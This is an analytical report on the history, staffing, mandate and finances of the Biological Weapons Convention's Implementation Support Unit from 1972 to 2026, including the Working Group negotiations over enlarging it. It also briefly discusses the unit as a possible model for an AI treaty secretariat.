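# The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit as a model for an AI treaty secretariat

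## A treaty without staff, and the decision to create a three-person unit (1972–2006)

The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) is the standing staff of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It began with three posts in Geneva. A treaty's secretariat, the permanent staff that serves its member states, can do anything from arranging meetings to carrying out inspections, and the ISU's role is near the limited end of that range. People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence can therefore read it as proof that a ban on a dangerous technology needs very little staff, or as a warning against trying to support a ban with so few people.

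### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, and by 2006 it had 155 states parties, the countries bound by it. *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2007) goes through the obligations article by article. Under Article I, states parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Other articles oblige them to destroy existing stocks, not to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and to take whatever national measures the ban requires. Article X commits them to cooperate in peaceful biology, which many developing countries regard as what they receive in return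 for accepting the ban.

Whether Article I permits a biological agent depends on its purpose. The same pathogen culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant, so finding it does little to show whether a state has broken the treaty. This makes verification (checking whether a state complies with a treaty, through procedures such as declarations and inspections) harder than it is for missiles, for example. The BWC contains no verification procedures and sets up no organisation. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V, as Cuba did in 1997, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done by 2006. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a secret weapons programme for years under these rules.

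The states parties built up a calendar of meetings instead of an organisation. They take their main decisions at Review Conferences, held about every five years. Article XII required only the first, in 1980, and the states parties chose to hold all the later ones. The Meeting of States Parties, a shorter annual gathering, began in 2003 and later took on budgets and the ISU's yearly report. Both work by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision.

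The BWC's closest equivalent to a reporting system is its confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual reports in which governments describe relevant laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. States parties agreed on them in 1986 and extended them in 1991. Pearson and Sims (2006), in *Successful Outcomes for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference*, list the resulting forms, lettered A to G, which also cover national legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The commitment is political, not legal, and most states had not kept it. Arms Control Today's *States Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* puts the 2006 total at a record 54 reports, from about a third of the membership.

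Funding comes from assessed and voluntary contributions. States parties owe assessed contributions under an agreed scale, which for the BWC follows the UN's scale, adjusted for the difference in membership. Donors choose to give voluntary contributions, often for a named purpose.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

During the 1990s the states parties tried to add verification to the BWC, which the nuclear and chemical treaties already had. A group of government experts studied possible verification methods in 1992 and 1993. In 1994 a Special Conference mandated an Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to work on strengthening the BWC, including through verification. The Group started work in January 1995 and from July 1997 negotiated the text of a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty.

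The protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons (OPBW), modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. A technical secretariat would have processed mandatory declarations, visited declared facilities and investigated suspected breaches. Governments took the prospect seriously. The Dutch and the Swiss competed fiercely to host the OPBW, according to *BTWC Review Conference* (2006), a series of daily reports that Richard Guthrie wrote for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a non-governmental group.

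In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to deter a country bent on acquiring biological weapons and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Better drafting might have met the second objection by protecting biodefence work and trade secrets, but no drafting would have met the first, which rests on the nature of the technology. Sims found that the US government was still convinced in 2006 that the BWC is unverifiable. The European Union, however, kept verification as a long-term goal, and in December 2004 a UN high-level panel called for a return to negotiations on a credible verification protocol.

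The Ad Hoc Group's last session ended in August 2001 without agreement even on a procedural report. That December, on the final day of the Fifth Review Conference, the American official John Bolton tried to end the Group's mandate, and the conference broke off for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, its president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a plan for annual meetings from 2003 to 2005 to discuss five topics, which delegations could accept or refuse but not amend. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) says the states parties decided "in 2001 to take a new approach", which understates the deadlock that preceded Tóth's plan.

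The case for permanent staff grew out of those annual meetings, which the UN disarmament department had only 1.7 posts to prepare. The ISU thus developed from a conference service, not from the plan for an OPBW, which nobody was trying to revive by 2006.

### The decision of December 2006

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva from 20 November to 8 December 2006 under Masood Khan, Pakistan's ambassador. Part III of the conference's *Final Document* (2006) provides for an ISU with three full-time staff within the Geneva branch of the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs. BWC states parties would pay for the unit directly from 2007 to 2011, rather than through the UN's regular budget. BWPP notes that some delegations were confused about the source of funding until the last days of the conference.

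The mandate has two headings. Under administrative support, the unit was to:

- service the meetings that the Review Conference had agreed and prepare their documents;
- help states parties communicate with one another and, on request, with international organisations;
- help them, on request, to make contact with scientific and academic institutions and non-governmental organisations;
- act as the focal point for information that states parties send or receive about the BWC;
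- support states parties, "as appropriate", in carrying out the conference's decisions and recommendations.

Under CBMs, it was to:

- receive the annual reports and distribute them to states parties;
- send states parties notices about their annual submissions;
- compile data on CBMs and inform each Meeting of States Parties about participation;
- build and maintain a secure website that only states parties could open;
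- serve as an exchange point for help with preparing the reports;
- facilitate activities to raise participation, where states parties had agreed on them.

Later paragraphs also required the unit to develop an electronic version of the CBM forms, enter paper submissions into the website if the sender consented, and announce the 15 April deadline at least three months ahead. The unit had a small part in recruiting new members. It was to support the chairs of the annual meetings in that work, keep a list of national contacts, and gather information on countries' progress towards ratification. UN Geneva overstated this role when it described the ISU as having a mandate to persuade the remaining countries to join. The BWC Sixth Review Conference left the persuading to states parties and the chairs.

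The list ended by stating that the mandate "will be limited to the above-mentioned tasks". The unit could not judge whether a CBM was accurate, ask a government to explain one, visit a laboratory or look into a suspicious outbreak. Complaints of a breach still went to the Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General remained responsible for investigating alleged use. Under wording proposed by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, neither the ISU nor anyone else could circulate a state's CBM information further without that state's express permission. The unit was also not guaranteed to last beyond 2011, when the next Review Conference would evaluate its performance and review its mandate.

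### What states cut to reach consensus

Proposals before the conference varied in ambition. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an international panel led by the former weapons inspector Hans Blix, recommended in 2006 that the BWC have a standing secretariat, but no government pursued the idea at the conference. In March 2006, Pearson and Sims asked only for "small interim institutional support" to service annual meetings and help states with implementation. Norway submitted a paper on a support unit, and a group of Latin American states submitted one on a support facility.

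Observers had expected the United States to resist any central staff. By the end of the first week, though, BWPP saw a consensus forming around a small unit, and three people soon became the usual figure. Japan and others worried about cost. The word "three" stayed in bold type, which marked text not yet agreed, until 7 December, but nobody seems to have pressed for another number. Since the new unit would absorb the work of the existing 1.7 posts, the net gain was 1.3 posts. Guthrie called this extremely modest. Support for two action plans under the chemical weapons treaty had taken more than two full-time people, even though they could draw on the OPCW's other staff. The UN committee that oversees Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, had support costs of nearly $2 million a year. Guthrie warned delegations against giving the unit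 more tasks than three people could perform.

Several states wanted the unit to follow up on CBM declarations, and Switzerland wanted it to check whether the information in them was plausible. Arms Control Today reports that opponents of a stronger institution, led by the United States, blocked both ideas. The United States saw supporting the annual meetings as the unit's main function, and one of its conditions for accepting a unit was a built-in expiry date.

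The conference could not agree even to have the ISU send reminders. Under drafts from 1 December onwards, the ISU would have sent a notice to any state whose CBM was a month late. Algeria objected that reminders were appropriate only for legal obligations, and the provision was dropped. Pearson (2006), in *The Biological Weapons Convention Sixth Review Conference*, points out that Algeria had never submitted a CBM and calls its logic unclear, given that every delegation said it wanted more participation. Under the consensus rule, Algeria could block the provision without persuading any other delegation.

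The largest cut to the ISU's proposed role came from a dispute that was not about the unit itself. Western states wanted an action plan on national implementation, meaning the laws and controls that each country needs to enforce the ban at home. Under the draft of 1 December, the unit would have collected information on national measures, matched requests for help with offers, and, in one of two wordings, advised governments on legislation. The non-aligned states responded with a plan on Article X, under which the unit would have run a database of opportunities for scientific cooperation and technology transfer. Khan merged the two plans into a text that still gave the ISU seven tasks, including the database and an annual progress report, although the advice on legislation had already been dropped.

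The United States objected to the passages on peaceful cooperation and Iran insisted on keeping them. To save the rest of the package, Khan dropped the plan on the last day, and the tasks with it. Pearson puts much of the blame on timing, because the non-aligned group tabled its proposal late and the conference ran out of time. He also concedes that fundamental disagreements remained. These look like the better explanation, since more time would probably not have changed the American position. A senior American official told Arms Control Today that the United States was "not going to allow" other countries to recast the BWC as anything but a security treaty.

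The unit's small size, its narrow mandate and the lack of verification therefore have different origins. Delegations agreed on the size with little argument, on grounds of cost. Disputes over CBMs and Article X, unrelated to staff numbers, narrowed the mandate. Delegations did not negotiate verification, because positions had not changed since 2001 and nobody wanted to wreck the meeting over it. They also kept the ISU well apart from the OPBW, as one late amendment shows. The Netherlands itself proposed adding "in Geneva" to the text on the unit's location. BWPP took this as the clearest sign that states did not see the ISU as the start of a larger organisation, since the Dutch would hardly have risked their claim to host one.

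### A landmark or a low aim

UN Geneva called the decision a landmark because the BWC has no provision for institutional support. A South African delegate considered the ISU the most positive result of the conference, and Pearson judged it "a long overdue step forward" despite its tightly constrained mandate. The praise is fair if the decision is compared with the preceding 31 years, or with December 2001.

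Sims counts the ISU among the conference's successes and calls it a good compromise between a standing secretariat and the status quo, but he attributes the success first of all to everyone's modest aims. He thinks the BWC needed more, and that the states parties could have created a set of interim bodies: an annual meeting free to discuss the whole treaty, or failing that an oversight committee, supported by scientific and legal advisory panels and a standing secretariat. All of these could have expired at the next Review Conference unless renewed, so the American wish for an end date did not in itself rule them out. Instead, the new unit would have to make up for the missing institutions alone, which Sims thought was "asking too much of it". Despite the praise for the ISU, a member of the South African delegation described the BWC as "still very, very ill".

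How much the three-person unit could do depended partly on how states would interpret a few vague phrases. BWPP noted that several of the administrative tasks, such as supporting the conference's decisions "as appropriate", could be read broadly or narrowly. Sims thought a surviving reference to "comprehensive implementation" of the BWC left similar room for interpretation. He added that the unit would need to be cautious because it had to report every year and would be evaluated in 2011.

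## What the unit did with three posts (2007–2022)

By the unit's third year, its staff were reading their mandate broadly, though Sims had expected them to be cautious. The *2009 Report of the Implementation Support Unit* lists three staff members, Richard Lennane (head), Piers Millett (political affairs officer) and Ngoc Phuong Huynh (associate political affairs officer). An intern helped from August. The report credits very few tasks to one person, so it does not show how the three divided the work.

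### A working year

In 2009 the unit supported two week-long meetings in Geneva, one of experts in August and the Meeting of States Parties in December. The staff registered delegates, wrote background papers on disease surveillance, drafted the chairman's speeches and letters, prepared the official reports and advised on procedure. They also looked for money to bring people to Geneva. Eleven countries asked for help with sending experts to the August meeting, and after discussions with the unit, three governments paid for experts from ten states parties.

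The CBM cycle began on 14 January, when Lennane wrote to governments about the April deadline. Of the 62 states that had reported by November, 36 had met the deadline. The unit posted the reports on its restricted website, except one that the sender wanted circulated only on paper. It also posted ten on the public site. Staff advised about ten governments on taking part, wrote sample reports for beginners and worked with European Union (EU) experts on a manual.

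Five states parties asked for help with national implementation. The unit referred one to an EU assistance programme, was arranging model legislation in their own languages for two, and was looking for organisations to train officials in the other two. It also kept a database of 2,101 national measures from 121 states parties. Collecting these measures and matching requests with offers were two of the tasks dropped in 2006, but the staff did them under the general wording that remained.

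Other tasks depended more on governments. The 2006 conference had asked every state party to name a national contact point, but only 68 had done so, one more than in 2008. To encourage countries outside the BWC to join, the unit prepared the chairman's letters to them and took part in his meetings with their representatives.

The unit went furthest beyond conference service in its work with scientists. It coordinated the addition of a security element to iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and joined a safety group for amateur biologists. In all, it organised, co-hosted or attended 48 events in 2009 (including a few still to come when it reported), more than double the number in 2008. Its travel budget was $10,000, so it relied on governments and host organisations for additional support. Demand exceeded what its three staff could do, and the unit suggested that states parties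 start thinking about a larger staff and mandate before the 2011 Review Conference.

### Membership and CBM reports

The BWC had 155 states parties in December 2006 and 163 in 2009. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties* (2018) gives 179 at the end of 2017 and 182 by September 2018. Participation in CBMs also rose, though less steadily. In the table below, the figures up to 2009 come from the unit's own report, the 2017 total from the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *MSP report 5*, and the 2022 total from CBW Events (2022), Guthrie's reporting service.

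| Year | CBM reports | Share of states parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 33 | 22% |
| 2006 | 56 | 36% |
| 2007 | 65 | 41% |
| 2009 (to 1 November) | 62 | 38% |
| 2017 (to 4 December) | 74 | 41% |
| 2022 (before year's end) | 95 | about half |

The unit can take credit for only part of this rise. The number of reports had already grown by 23 in the three years before the unit existed. It grew by another nine in the unit's first year and then levelled off, as the unit acknowledged. The share of states taking part was the same in 2017 as in 2007, because new members joined about as fast as new reports came in. The clearest improvement came after 2017, the year the unit thanked Germany for paying to update the electronic reporting platform. Easier reporting probably helped, and the platform needed staff to run it. But donors were paying for workshops and training in the same years, and the figures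 don't separate their effect from the unit's.

It is also hard to tell whether the unit's work led countries to join the convention, because governments that send officials to a BWC workshop may already be thinking of joining. The EU pointed out in 2017 that all four countries that had joined in the previous two years had attended events it sponsored. The unit helped with such events, including a workshop for Pacific island states in July 2017, and the Pacific island of Niue joined less than a year later.

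The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. In 2009 Lebanon, Moldova and Tunisia filled in none of the forms, yet they counted towards the total of 62 because they had sent some additional information. Slovenia made declarations on five of the eight forms in 2008, including the one on past weapons and defence programmes, but in 2009 it answered "nothing to declare" on all eight. An official probably confused that answer with "nothing new to declare". The unit had no mandate to judge CBMs, and it printed both sets of answers without comment.

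That left other governments to judge the material, and few of them seem to have read it. Only 45 states parties opened the restricted website between January and early November 2009, and 19 did so less than once a month. More staff would not have changed this without a wider mandate.

### What the unit cost

Budget totals for the BWC usually cover both the unit and the meetings, so they overstate what the staff cost. Hart's *Biological arms control* reports estimates that Daniel Feakes, by then the unit's chief, presented in December 2017. The estimated cost of the BWC for 2017–20 was $1,109,500 a year, including $208,100, apparently also per year, for the Meeting of States Parties. That leaves about $900,000, most of it presumably for the unit.

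An earlier estimate suggests a similar sum. For 2011, the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2010) listed $1,246,100 for conference servicing, with the unit as a separate item, and Hart gives a total of $2,010,300. If the two figures cover the same activities, about $764,000 was left for the unit.

In 2011, when a Review Conference was held, most of the money went on meetings. In a year with only a short annual meeting, most of it went on staff, so a shortfall was more likely to threaten their contracts.

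### Arrears and the Working Capital Fund

Late payment became a serious problem when the UN changed its accounting in late 2015. A new management system limited the UN's ability to move money between budget lines, according to the Arms Control Association's *As 2020 Dawns, Disarmament Treaties Face Financial Hardship*. Officials could no longer commit money to a BWC meeting or a staff contract before it arrived.

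On 21 March 2017 the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three depositaries, warned the other states parties in a joint letter that the available money would extend the unit's staff contracts only to the end of April. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) called the letter "a remarkable act". A month later, Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017) reported that the contracts had been extended to the end of the year. The support unit of a sister treaty on conventional weapons did stop work for a time in 2018 because there was no money to pay its staff.

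BWC states parties had planned to meet for four days in December 2018 but could afford only three formal days. On the Thursday, delegates met informally in a room normally used for side events, without interpretation, which put some at a disadvantage.

The debt behind this was small. The BioWeapons Prevention Project put it at about $236,000, some of it several years old, and reported that roughly 90 per cent of contributions arrived each year. Brazil owed about half of the debt. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* found that five countries owed more than three quarters of it.

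Brazil wanted the meeting's report not to cite budget constraints as the reason for the informal day. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Rapport de la Réunion des États parties de 2018* (2018) refers only to the "financial environment" when describing that day. But it names three causes of the wider problem: states that did not pay, states that paid late, and the UN's funding requirements for activities outside its regular budget.

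Brazil strongly opposed penalties, and the meeting settled on milder measures. It created a Working Capital Fund, funded by voluntary contributions. When assessed contributions are late, the UN can draw on the fund to cover money it reasonably expects to receive, based on the collection rate and payment pattern of the previous three years. Staff contracts take priority when the fund is used. The UN must repay the fund from assessed contributions within twelve months.

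The meeting also limited how much of each year's budget the UN could commit, based on the average collection rate of the previous three years. The UN could commit more only once incoming payments showed that more would be available. At a collection rate of 90 per cent, it could at first commit $900,000 of a $1 million budget. Delegates had objected to an earlier version of this idea because states that paid in full would get only 90 per cent of what they had paid for.

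The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notified governments on 7 May 2019 that the fund had been formally established, according to UNODA's *News from 2019* (2019). By late November it held about $275,000, the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported. At the 2017 estimate, that would have covered less than four months of the unit's costs. The fund could help with late payments but not replace money that never came, so Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018) described it as a short-term fix.

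Even so, the finances became more stable. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) welcomed the improvement and kept the fund. States parties had considered financing it through assessed contributions but left it dependent on donors.

### What donors paid for

The assessed budget paid for the unit's basic work, but much of its work outside Geneva needed voluntary funding. Australia helped to finance a Pacific workshop on joining the BWC in 2018, and Japan helped to finance a project on responding to biological attacks. Ireland paid for an update of the database on peaceful cooperation, and Canada had earlier helped to translate background material into Russian. From 2012, a voluntarily funded sponsorship programme brought delegates from developing countries to meetings.

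The EU was the largest donor among those with published totals. Hart puts its spending on BWC support, including 26 workshops, at €6.3 million (about $7.7 million) between 2006 and 2017. That averages roughly $650,000 a year, not much less than the unit appears to have cost. UNODA now puts the EU's total at more than €14 million, mostly for training and other support in developing countries.

Donors gave this money for particular purposes. The EU's projects have covered new membership, national laws and education, among other things, and in 2017 the EU listed membership and national implementation among its own priorities for the BWC. Many developing countries wanted help with the same things, so the overlap between the EU's priorities and its projects does not show that donors distorted the unit's work. Still, a task with a sponsor could go ahead while an equally useful one without a sponsor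 waited. The Ninth Review Conference required the unit to list gifts in its annual report and use them only for tasks in its mandate.

A more practical problem was that funding was temporary. The EU paid through a series of separate decisions, each with an end date. The first covered 2006 and 2007 and the next began in 2009, which left 2008 without one. An Africa programme backed by the Global Partnership, a group of governments that finances work against weapons of mass destruction, runs from 2022 to 2026. It helps countries draft laws, prepare CBMs and set up contact points, and they may still need that help after the programme ends.

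### Two renewals without a new post

The Seventh Review Conference met in December 2011, two years after the unit had raised the question of expansion. It renewed the unit's mandate for 2012 to 2016 and gave it more work, but left it with three posts. The unit's *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018) lists the new tasks: building and running a database of requests for and offers of assistance, reporting each year on any matches, administering the sponsorship programme, and collecting national reports on peaceful cooperation. States parties had accepted a database much like the one dropped in 2006, but had not agreed to pay for extra staff to run it.

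In 2016 South Africa submitted a paper on future planning for the unit, and the non-aligned states included the unit in their proposals for the final document. The Eighth Review Conference again renewed the mandate without a new post, for 2017 to 2021, and asked the unit to make the database easier to use. The unit's history of these conferences does not record which governments opposed more staff, or why. Cost probably mattered, given the UN's new cash rules. But according to Hart, the most divisive issue was whether future meetings should work towards a legally binding instrument. The conference could not agree on a substantive work programme, which made it harder to argue that the unit needed more people to support one.

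The pandemic delayed the next Review Conference until November 2022. The same three officials who had served the 2018 meeting, Feakes, Hermann Lampalzer and Ngoc Phuong van der Blij, ran its secretariat with help from two assistants, a consultant and four interns.

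## The attempt to enlarge the unit (2022–December 2026)

In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference gave the unit its first new post in sixteen years, but only for 2023 to 2027. The post covers some of the work on peaceful cooperation under Article X, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The conference also set up a Working Group, open to all states parties, to recommend ways to "strengthen and institutionalise" the BWC.

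The Group's seven subjects included CBMs, national implementation, institutional arrangements and verification, which had been off the agenda since the protocol failed in 2001. The conference also asked it to design two standing bodies, called mechanisms, one to finance and coordinate peaceful cooperation and one to advise governments on new science. The Group received 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The Group works by consensus, and its recommendations take effect only if a Review Conference or a Special Conference adopts them.

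### The plan for seven posts

On 1 October 2025, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who has chaired the Group since August 2024, submitted a full set of recommendations for delegations to negotiate. This text, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), would make the fourth post permanent and add three more, for a total of seven.

The draft would also end the need to renew the unit every five years. The ISU would keep operating unless states parties decided otherwise, although each Review Conference would still review its mandate and performance. Because states parties decide by consensus, a single state could no longer let the unit lapse by refusing to renew it, as has been possible in principle until now, and could instead block a decision to abolish it.

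Most of the other institutional proposals concern money. Each Review Conference would adopt a five-year budget that also covers the next Review Conference, and states would receive an invoice for each year's share. The budget would include a 5 per cent contingency for overruns and unplanned spending. The target for the Working Capital Fund, the reserve for late payments, would be a full year's costs, though contributions would remain voluntary. States that had failed to meet their commitments for three years or more could be offered a payment plan.

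The sums are modest. In August 2025 the unit estimated that a new round of verification talks would cost about $600,000 a year, which CBW Events (2025) put at roughly 30 per cent of the BWC's annual budget. That implies a budget of about $2 million. On that basis, the contingency would come to about $100,000 a year, and the reserve target would be about seven times what the fund held in late 2019. The contingency alone would not make up for unpaid dues. If states again paid only 90 per cent of what they owed, a budget with 5 per cent added would bring in less than 95 per cent of the planned costs.

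The draft recommends that states parties continue to develop options for a dedicated organisation, which could eventually replace the proposed seven-post unit.

### What three more people would have to do

With seven posts, the unit would have more staff relative to the BWC's membership than ever before. The three posts of 2006 served 155 states parties, or about 52 per post. By 2018 the figure had risen to 61, because membership had grown and the staff had not. Kiribati became the 189th state party in May 2025. At that membership, there are 47 states parties per post with four posts, only slightly fewer than in 2006, and there would be 27 with seven, about half the 2006 figure.

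The ratio is a poor guide to workload, though, because the draft would also give the unit many more tasks. The table below lists the main ones.

| Area | What the unit would do | Source of money in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation mechanism | Administer a fund, advise on and monitor projects, support a 20-country Steering Group | Assessed contributions for the Steering Group's annual meeting, voluntary ones for projects |
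| Science mechanism | Support a Review Group with one expert per country, a 25-member Reporting Committee and temporary groups | Mainly assessed contributions |
| Verification talks | Serve a new working group for about 20 days a year | Not specified |
| CBMs | Run regular courses and e-learning, coordinate a network of helpers, improve the online platform | Assessed and voluntary contributions |
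| Databases | Build a register of help available to a country attacked with biological weapons (Article VII), and combine the unit's online tools in one portal | Assessed and voluntary contributions |
| Voluntary transparency exercises | Run a platform for sharing lessons from them | Voluntary contributions |
| National implementation | Support governments that ask for help | Money, goods and experts from states parties |

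The unit now serves 15 days of Working Group meetings a year and a three-day Meeting of States Parties. For the new bodies, the draft provides for 20 days of verification talks (a provisional figure), ten days of science meetings and four days for the Steering Group. If the annual meeting stayed at three days, the total would roughly double, from 18 days to 37, while the staff grew by three quarters.

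The cooperation mechanism would add year-round work, most of it unlike conference service. Staff would help governments design projects, check with other organisations that nobody was already funding the same thing, pay out the money and account for it.

The draft is also inconsistent about the three new posts. Its main text creates them to cover all the additional work, but the annex on the science mechanism approves three "dedicated full-time staff positions" for that mechanism alone. If these are the same posts, cooperation projects, CBM training and the databases would get no new staff. If they are separate, the unit would need ten posts. One delegate raised the question in February 2026, asking how many staff the cooperation mechanism would get and seeking the same approach for both mechanisms, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

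Some of the listed work is already under way, so the table overstates the increase. In August 2025, Feakes, still the unit's chief, reported 55 training activities on CBMs since 2022, with 1,888 participants from 145 states parties (United Nations, 2025). A record 113 states submitted CBMs in 2024, about 60 per cent of the membership. The number of states that had never submitted one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. These results are much better than those of the unit's first decade, and the unit achieved them with at most four posts and donors' help. Donors are also funding early work on Article VII. An American contribution supported a workshop and a tabletop exercise that the unit ran in 2026 with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (UNODA, 2026).

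Under the draft, the unit could compile factual information on CBMs to help governments identify trends, but it still could not question a report. Governments still pay little attention to one another's reports. When the unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points in 2024, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports.

The new staff would support talks about verification but would not do any verification themselves. The talks would consider on-site and off-site checks, mandatory declarations and the possible creation of a dedicated organisation. Their results would go to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states called a Special Conference sooner.

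### How consensus limits a unit of any size

Extra staff help little when governments cannot agree, as was clear at the annual meetings. CBW Events reports that the 2023 and 2024 meetings held no substantive discussions, so there was no proper debate on the unit's annual reports. The apparent cause was a dispute over observers, who include international organisations and non-governmental groups. Russia objects to their having the right to address BWC meetings. It raised the point again in February 2026, when delegates discussed whether large donors should have observer rights in the Steering Group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The objection affects the unit in practice because the EU, one of its main donors, is not a state party.

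The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled a general debate for that December, with the budget and the unit's report on the last day. The meeting did not use all its scheduled days, and delegations spent the spare time negotiating the Working Group's draft.

Russia also stopped an attempt to set up the two mechanisms early. During 2024 many delegations came to favour adopting them at a Special Conference in 2025. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia put forward an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that the plan's supporters disputed. The mandate says that the Group will adopt its report "at the completion of its work" and that a Special Conference may then consider it, which leaves unclear whether a conference can consider part of the package before the Group finishes the rest. Thirty-nine states, including the United States,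 submitted a paper defending their own interpretation. The paper made no difference, because a Special Conference would also have needed consensus to conclude anything.

The October 2025 draft would leave the new mechanisms open to the same kind of obstruction. The Steering Group would select cooperation projects by consensus. The Meeting of States Parties, which had just gone two years without a substantive discussion, would then approve them as a single package, so an objection to one project could hold up all the others. The science mechanism could set up a temporary expert group only if no state party objected in writing. Such objections could leave the unit's staff with nothing to carry out, even if they had prepared every project and nomination on time.

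Many delegations therefore want the annual meeting to be able to take decisions between Review Conferences. Others want to reserve that power for the Review Conference, which could stall a mechanism for five years if the conference failed to agree on it. Five years is a long time in this field. Meyer opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that artificial intelligence had been used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The Review Conference has delegated a decision to the annual meeting before. When it could not agree on a work programme in 2016, it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one.

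### The negotiations of 2026

The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025. CBW Events (2025) reported that delegations had formally agreed about half of Meyer's draft by the close of the December session. The Group added a session in February 2026, and by its end delegations had agreed about 75 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The figure reached 93.5 per cent on 21 August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These percentages measure the amount of text agreed, and the hardest passages were left until last. Even formal agreement is provisional, since no state has to stand by it if the whole report fails.

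On 11 February delegations accepted the paragraph on enlarging the unit but left both the number of new posts and the total in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Meyer said the figures would have to wait for a clearer idea of the resources needed. At the American delegate's request, the paragraph now says what the unit "should" consist of, since only the Review Conference can decide. Delegations did not agree on the figures in August either, so seven posts remained a proposal when the unit circulated the seventh revision of the draft on 27 August.

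Delegations made more progress on other parts of the package. In February they provisionally agreed on the portal, which would be built with donor money and run on assessed contributions. In August they completed the section on CBMs and almost all the topics for the verification talks. They had also agreed to use assessed contributions to fund the experts on the science mechanism's Reporting Committee.

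Several disputes were still open at the end of August:

- **Decision-making:** whether the new bodies must work by consensus, and what the annual meeting may decide.
- **Trade restrictions:** how to treat sanctions and refusals of export licences, which some importing countries regard as contrary to Article X.
- **The cooperation fund:** whether donors other than states parties may contribute, and what role they would have in the Steering Group.
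- **Verification:** whether the talks should consider legally binding measures.
- **Scientific experts:** how to word the requirements for gender balance and geographical representation.

The dispute over the fund could affect how much money the unit administers. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The United States opposed settling the text to allow outside donors, although every other delegation that spoke supported a wider pool of donors. India pointed out that the fund was originally meant to draw on assessed contributions, and that the move to voluntary contributions was already a concession.

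Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and he thinks a few delegations are holding up a package that the vast majority support. His daily accounts also show the United States resisting several points, including outside donors and the wording on gender and geography. Delegations from several regions told him that others needed to make concessions, and many felt they had already conceded a lot.

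Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, addressed the August session on his last working day in Geneva. He remained optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and years of work might have been in vain, according to the United Nations transcript. Guthrie thinks many states would be unwilling to commit another four years to a process that might produce nothing. Some delegates were already wondering whether to work through a different treaty, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious candidate.

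As of 5 December 2026, the Group had yet to hold its final session, which is scheduled for 7 to 11 December (UNODA, 2026). The Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December and is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. The fourth post will expire that year unless the conference extends it.

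## How the unit serves as a model or a warning for AI agreements (2020–2026)

People who study catastrophic risks were citing the unit's size several years before governments began to negotiate over seven posts. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the BWC with a fast-food restaurant. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with Ord, includes the comparison in a list of surprising facts from the book: the BWC "has just four employees, and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's". The wording comes from the interviewer's notes and may differ from Ord's.

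Ord gives the BWC's annual budget as $1.4 million, a little above the official estimate of $1.1 million a year for 2017–20, so Ord did not exaggerate how small it was. Ord's comparison with a restaurant's budget is more an illustration than a measurement, because a restaurant's "budget" could mean its sales or its costs. The comparison is also out of date, since the BWC's budget had reached about $2 million by 2025.

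Ord's number of employees is harder to explain. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) describes a "3-person" unit, and the unit did not get a fourth staff position until 2023. Ord may have counted someone on temporary funding.

An appendix to Ord's book recommends bringing the BWC into line with the chemical weapons treaty by raising its budget to $80 million, increasing its staff to match and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. The McDonald's comparison alone leaves out the power to investigate, which matters more than the other two changes. The appendix deals with AI separately, recommending international collaboration on safety without proposing a treaty body, and Ord did not present the BWC as a lesson for AI.

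One can accept Ord's point about the BWC without sharing Ord's view of the danger. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) rejects Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 as unsupported. But Thorstad largely agrees with Ord about the failures of governance, including the BWC's tiny staff and lack of any effective way to monitor compliance.

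### The BWC in writing about AI agreements

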